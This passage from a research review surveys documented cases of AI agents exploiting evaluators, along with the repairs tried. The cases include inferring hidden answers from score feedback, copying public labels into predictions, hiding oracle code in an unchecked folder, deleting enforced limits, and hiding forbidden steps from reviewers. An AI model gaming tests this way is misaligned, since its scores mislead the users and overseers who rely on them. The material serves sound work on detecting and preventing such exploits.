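On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the private method reached 88.1% accuracy, compared with 95.0% for TextGrad without privacy. The published settings suggest that the scores contributed little to the 88.1%. Scores range from 0 to 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. If two prompts differ by ten percentage points in accuracy, the better one gets the higher noisy score only about 53% of the time. Most of the accuracy probably came from the model's existing ability and from sensible rewrites that needed no feedback.

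The same guarantee offers some protection against tampering, since a single corrupted record can't change the outcome much. This protection weakens quickly as more records are corrupted. Ten corrupted records could in principle make a particular prompt more than a thousand times as likely.

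## Cases observed in competitions, benchmarks and program search

Developers have also discovered leaks by accident, while building benchmarks or searching for better programs. A detailed record of such a case can show that a failure happens in a working system, and often what caused it, but not how common the failure is.

The cases involve two kinds of fault, which need different repairs. A *feedback fault* occurs when the evaluator's replies reveal too much, and less informative replies can fix it. If the evaluator gives a high score to an artefact that doesn't do its job, that is a *scoring fault*, which remains until someone corrects the evaluator. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether the exploit would still have worked if the evaluator had kept every result secret until the end. An agent couldn't have built a table of hidden answers without the replies, but a program that exploited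 a missing check would still have scored well.

### Replies that gave away the answers

ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026) has 134 tasks, from scientific problems to computer games, and gives agents at least 12 hours for each. It hides the grader by using two containers (isolated software environments). The agent works in the first, which holds the task materials and some local tests but none of the hidden evaluation data. When the agent submits, a server copies its work into a temporary second container, runs the hidden tests there, returns whatever feedback the task allows, and destroys the container.

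In the fluid-dynamics task mentioned earlier, the feedback included the absolute error for each case. The agent treated these errors as equations and recovered the hidden targets over more than 400 submissions. It then submitted a lookup table, which scored a perfect 1.000 without solving the problem. The best submission that used a physics model scored 0.165.

The two containers worked as intended, and the agent had no access to the grader's files. But the server sent the agent the information in its ordinary replies, so protecting the files wasn't enough, as was also the case with Harmony Harness.

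If the targets are a simple list of numbers, two submissions are enough to work out all of them from the absolute errors, so 400 submissions is surprisingly many. Each case's error may have combined many values, or the agent may have searched inefficiently. Either way, a limit of a few dozen submissions would probably have stopped this attack.

This is strong evidence about the mechanism, because the developers read the agent's trace and could compare its score with those of honest attempts. It is weaker evidence about ordinary use, because ByteDance found its cases while building tasks and running adversarial stress tests, so its developers were partly looking for such cases.

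A reply can also leak an answer without any calculation. In *CausalGame* (2026), a benchmark that tests causal reasoning in games, one reply included a field with the experiment's internal name, which revealed the hidden scenario. Agents repeated this name in their final reports in 20% to 62% of trials, depending on the model. The developers have since masked the name. These rates only roughly measure the leak's effect, because an agent could repeat the name without relying on it, or use it without mentioning it.

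### Lucky seeds and a trusted folder

Other *EdgeBench* tasks had faults in their scoring. One task was to write a controller for a simulated two-legged walker. The evaluator tested every controller on a single episode with the same random seed, so the conditions never changed. One controller scored 301.5 on that seed but averaged only about 12 over 100 local episodes.

This case combines both faults. A single episode was a poor measure of walking, and the repeated scores let the agent tune its controller to that episode. Hiding the scores from the agent would have prevented the tuning, but a lucky controller could still have scored as well as a good one.

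An agent playing the dungeon game NetHack removed the fixed random seed from its program after recognizing that more variable results gave it a better chance of a high score. Over 311 submissions, its best score was 1,501 and its mean was 484, so the best score overstated its average performance by a factor of about three.

In a third task, the checks against cheating skipped a folder called "baseline". An agent found this gap and moved code there that relied on an oracle, a ready-made source of correct results. Its submission solved 82 of 84 hidden cases and scored 0.980, while the best submission that followed the intended method scored 0.121. Less detailed feedback wouldn't have helped, because the agent exploited a gap in the checks.

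### Repairs and submission limits

ByteDance revised or excluded the affected tasks. The developers reduced feedback that could reveal targets, or combined it across cases. They also set submission limits and waiting periods, and tested random behaviour on several hidden seeds. They extended the checks to every folder the agent could write to, and blocked internet access for tasks whose answers might be online. *EdgeBench* acknowledges that these measures don't stop every adaptive attack.

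Combining the errors only slows the attack, since an agent can still change one answer at a time, but the slowdown makes submission limits more effective. For example, a 30-minute wait between submissions would allow only about 24 in a 12-hour run.

In an Anthropic study, AI agents researched how to train a strong model with a weaker model's labels. Anthropic removed the correct labels from the agents' environment and used a remote service to score the predictions they submitted. According to a secondary account in Claw Times, one agent still inferred the correct labels by changing individual answers and observing how its score changed.

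Anthropic had allowed unlimited submissions, which made the problem worse. But it reports that limits suppressed the exploits only when they were as strict as about ten submissions in hundreds of hours of work. Under any practical limit, the agents rationed their submissions and the same exploits reappeared. A limit strict enough to prevent leakage may be too strict for useful research.

### Labels within the agent's reach

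In many coding projects, the labels used for evaluation are in the same folder as the program. *Chasing the Public Score* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a user watches only the score and keeps demanding a higher one. It used 34 machine-learning tasks adapted from Kaggle competitions. The agent could read the labels of a public evaluation set, while a private set remained hidden. Each run lasted up to 30 rounds, and after each round the simulated user reported the public score and asked for another improvement.

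The agents exploited the public labels in 403 of 1,326 runs, and every task had at least one such run. (The paper's conclusion gives 462 without explaining the difference.) They most often copied the labels into their predictions or trained a model on them. GPT-5.4 identified the exploits. When human reviewers checked a sample, they found that it had missed 15 and wrongly flagged two, so the true number is probably higher.

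On a task of locating characters in historical Japanese texts, Claude Opus 4.6 converted the public labels into predictions. Its public score was 1.00 and its private score 0.00. The researchers then added a sentence to the prompt asking the agent to treat the labels as a held-out test, not as data for training or tuning. The agent decided not to train on them but still copied them into its predictions. The public score remained 1.00 and the private score rose to 0.01.

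An explicit ban worked much better. The researchers compared three prompts, using four agents on three tasks, with one run for each combination.

| Instruction about the public labels | Runs with an exploit |
|---|---|
| None | 12 of 12 |
| Treat them as a held-out test | 9 of 12 |
| Do not use them for training, tuning, calibration or direct prediction | 1 of 12 |

The held-out wording didn't explicitly forbid copying, so Claude Opus 4.6 arguably followed it literally. With no instruction at all, an agent could reasonably assume the user wanted a higher public score by any means. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), which describes cases of cheating by research agents, similarly reports that agents rarely cheated when the instructions forbade it. Still, removing the labels would make this exploit impossible, whereas a ban works only if the agent obeys it.

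The user's tone also affected how soon agents exploited the labels. They first did so after an average of about 20 rounds with mild encouragement and about four with impatient demands. With hostile messages that included swearing, the first exploit came at about round 12, so harsher pressure didn't always lead to earlier exploitation.

A private score doesn't always reveal copying so clearly. On a text-conversion task in Russian, Claude Sonnet 4.6 copied the public labels and scored 1.00 on the public set and 0.97 on the private set. With the ban, it scored 0.97 on both. Its earlier program already worked well on new items, so a user would have seen a gap of only three points. In these tasks the evaluator's replies revealed nothing new, because the agents already had the answers in their files.

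### Exploited evaluators in program search

In program search, a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to raise its score, and the search keeps a bug that inflates the score just as it keeps a real improvement.

*Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest example. A language model stores calculations for every token it reads, which takes up a lot of memory when the text is long. The researchers used OpenEvolve, an open-source system modelled on AlphaEvolve, to search for a rule that would discard most of this store with little loss of accuracy.

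Each program was supposed to return a fixed number of tokens to keep. In two of four runs, an edit removed the few characters of code that enforced this number, so the program kept everything. The evaluator didn't check how many tokens the program returned and awarded 95.6 points, the same as with no compression. When the researchers restored the missing code, the two programs scored 68.2 and 27.0. This final test was somewhat harder because the programs had to discard 88% of the tokens, compared with 83% in the search, but both scored well below the 84.6 of the project's main method.

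The same bug later ruined a longer search. After 1,073 rounds, OpenEvolve had found a genuine program that scored 90.7. By round 1,264, a version that scored 95.6 by again keeping every token had replaced it. This time the change was in a part of the file that comments marked as off-limits. OpenEvolve didn't enforce these marks, and its default prompt didn't mention them.

Poudel and colleagues recommend checking that a program returns the required number of tokens, all valid and unique, before calculating its score. A program that fails this check should count as invalid rather than receive a low score. They also propose rejecting any edit outside the permitted part of the file.

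AlphaEvolve's users describe similar problems. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) followed 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 experiments over three months. AlphaEvolve can't edit the evaluator, but the programs it writes can still feed the evaluator false information. One user reported that a program had created its own type of list and changed the meaning of "length", so an evaluator that checked the list's length could get a wrong number.

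Before each search, another model looked for known weaknesses in the evaluator. It caught many common ones, but the searches still regularly produced exploits. The mathematicians often noticed them by inspecting pictures or the mathematical objects that the programs produced, which was easier than reading a thousand lines of code. These accounts come from interviews, messages and logs. They establish that experts had to keep correcting their evaluators, but Bäuerle and colleagues don't report how many of the 2,300 experiments had this problem.

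The mathematicians sometimes had the opposite problem of too little feedback. One search for a small set of geometric planes made no progress, because a score that counted only complete solutions gave the model no direction. The team discussed giving partial credit, with a high penalty for anything left uncovered. This would guide the search better but also create another formula that a program could exploit.

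### Guidance from systems research

In *Let the Barbarians In*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) used OpenEvolve, GEPA and a third search system on ten problems in computer systems. They report four exploits, all due to faults in the scoring.

| Problem | What the program did | What made it possible |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing work among the specialized parts of a large model | Assigned zero weight to 97% of the parts | The evaluator didn't require at least one copy of each part |
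| Assigning models to graphics chips | Deleted the memory limit, then ignored the resulting error | The model could rewrite the entire file |
| Sending data between cloud services | Left out some of the data, which appeared to cut costs by 90% | The model could rewrite the entire file |
| Coordinating several AI agents | Bypassed a stage of the evaluation | A program could score well without completing the task |

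They recommend testing correctness separately from speed or cost, including adversarial tests, and penalizing long programs to discourage hard-coding. They also recommend starting with small edits instead of complete rewrites, which can keep important limits outside the part the model may change. This is sensible, but it works only if the software enforces the restriction. In Poudel and colleagues' longer search, OpenEvolve accepted a small edit to protected code.

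Cheng and colleagues also varied how much feedback the model received while writing schedules for cheap cloud computers that can become unavailable at short notice. The search reduced costs by 7.7% when the model received only the total cost, 13.0% with details of the five worst scenarios, and 10.2% with full details of every scenario. The researchers attribute the smaller reduction with full details to overfitting. The difference between 13.0% and 10.2% could also be due to chance, because the standard deviation between repeated runs was as high as 4% of the cost in their main experiments on the same problem.

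### A second agent that looks for exploits

In *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada (2026) added an automatic check to Vesper, their program-search system. After the evaluator scores a program, a second agent reads the code and judges whether it solves the problem or exploits the evaluator. Vesper excludes any program that fails this review, so later programs can't build on it.

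The task was to place 26 circles in a unit square, without overlaps, so that the sum of their radii was as large as possible. The second agent rejected 7.8% of the programs GPT-5.2-codex wrote in one condition and 16.6% in another, where the model could also consult a database of earlier attempts. It rejected none of the programs written by the weaker GPT-5.1-codex-mini.

Without the check, the stronger model produced scores above 10 billion, although the best human result was 2.634. Such scores are impossible because the circles' total area can't exceed 1, which limits the sum of their radii to √(26/π), or about 2.88. After the researchers discarded all scores above 3 from the unchecked runs, the best remaining result was 2.63599, the same as the best result with the check.

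A simple upper limit on the score worked as well as the check, so these results don't support Ishibashi and colleagues' report that the check improved the stronger model's search. With the weaker model, the check used part of the token budget, and the best results were slightly worse. A second agent should be more useful when nobody knows the highest possible score, or when an exploit produces a believable score. For example, a program that let its circles overlap slightly could score 2.64, which an upper limit of 3 wouldn't catch.

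We also don't know how accurate the check was. GPT-5.1-codex-mini did all the reviewing, and it is weaker than the model that wrote the code, so it may have missed subtle exploits or rejected legitimate programs.

### How often agents exploit an evaluator

Few records include the number of runs without a problem, but Anthropic (2026) monitored 1,601 runs by research agents in another study and excluded 2.4% of them for cheating. In some of the excluded runs, the agent resubmitted the same method to try for a luckier score, much like the agent playing NetHack. In others, the agent built training data that imitated the benchmark or hid a forbidden step from the automated review.

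The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes two AI models tested as agents on four benchmarks. The developers found that all four were open to cheating, because solutions were available online or in the version history of the code. They removed the leaked history before running the tests, then looked for these particular exploits and found no significant cheating. The result is an encouraging sign that the repair worked, but it doesn't rule out other kinds of cheating.

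These rates can't be combined into a general estimate, because each depends on a particular weakness and on the models tested. More capable models may also exploit evaluators more often. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the rank correlation between an agent's ability and its rate of exploitation was 0.77. *CausalGame* reports a similar pattern, and Vesper's check rejected programs only from the stronger of its two models. A low rate measured on an older model may underestimate the rate for a newer one.

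Published cases are also skewed toward exploits that are easy to notice. A perfect score on a difficult physics task or a sum of radii above 10 billion stands out, but an exploit that adds two points looks like ordinary progress.

Even someone who reads the traces can miss an exploit. *Aligning Autoresearch* includes HackBench, a test of monitoring methods with 169 records of cheating. The researchers inserted the cheating in 128 of them because natural examples were hard to collect. The median record has 264 commands and more than a million characters, but only one command that involves cheating.

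Keeping these records lets people investigate later. NIST, the US standards agency, gives the example of SWE-bench. After someone discovered that agents could find solutions in the version history, people used the benchmark's public logs to measure how much agents had benefited.
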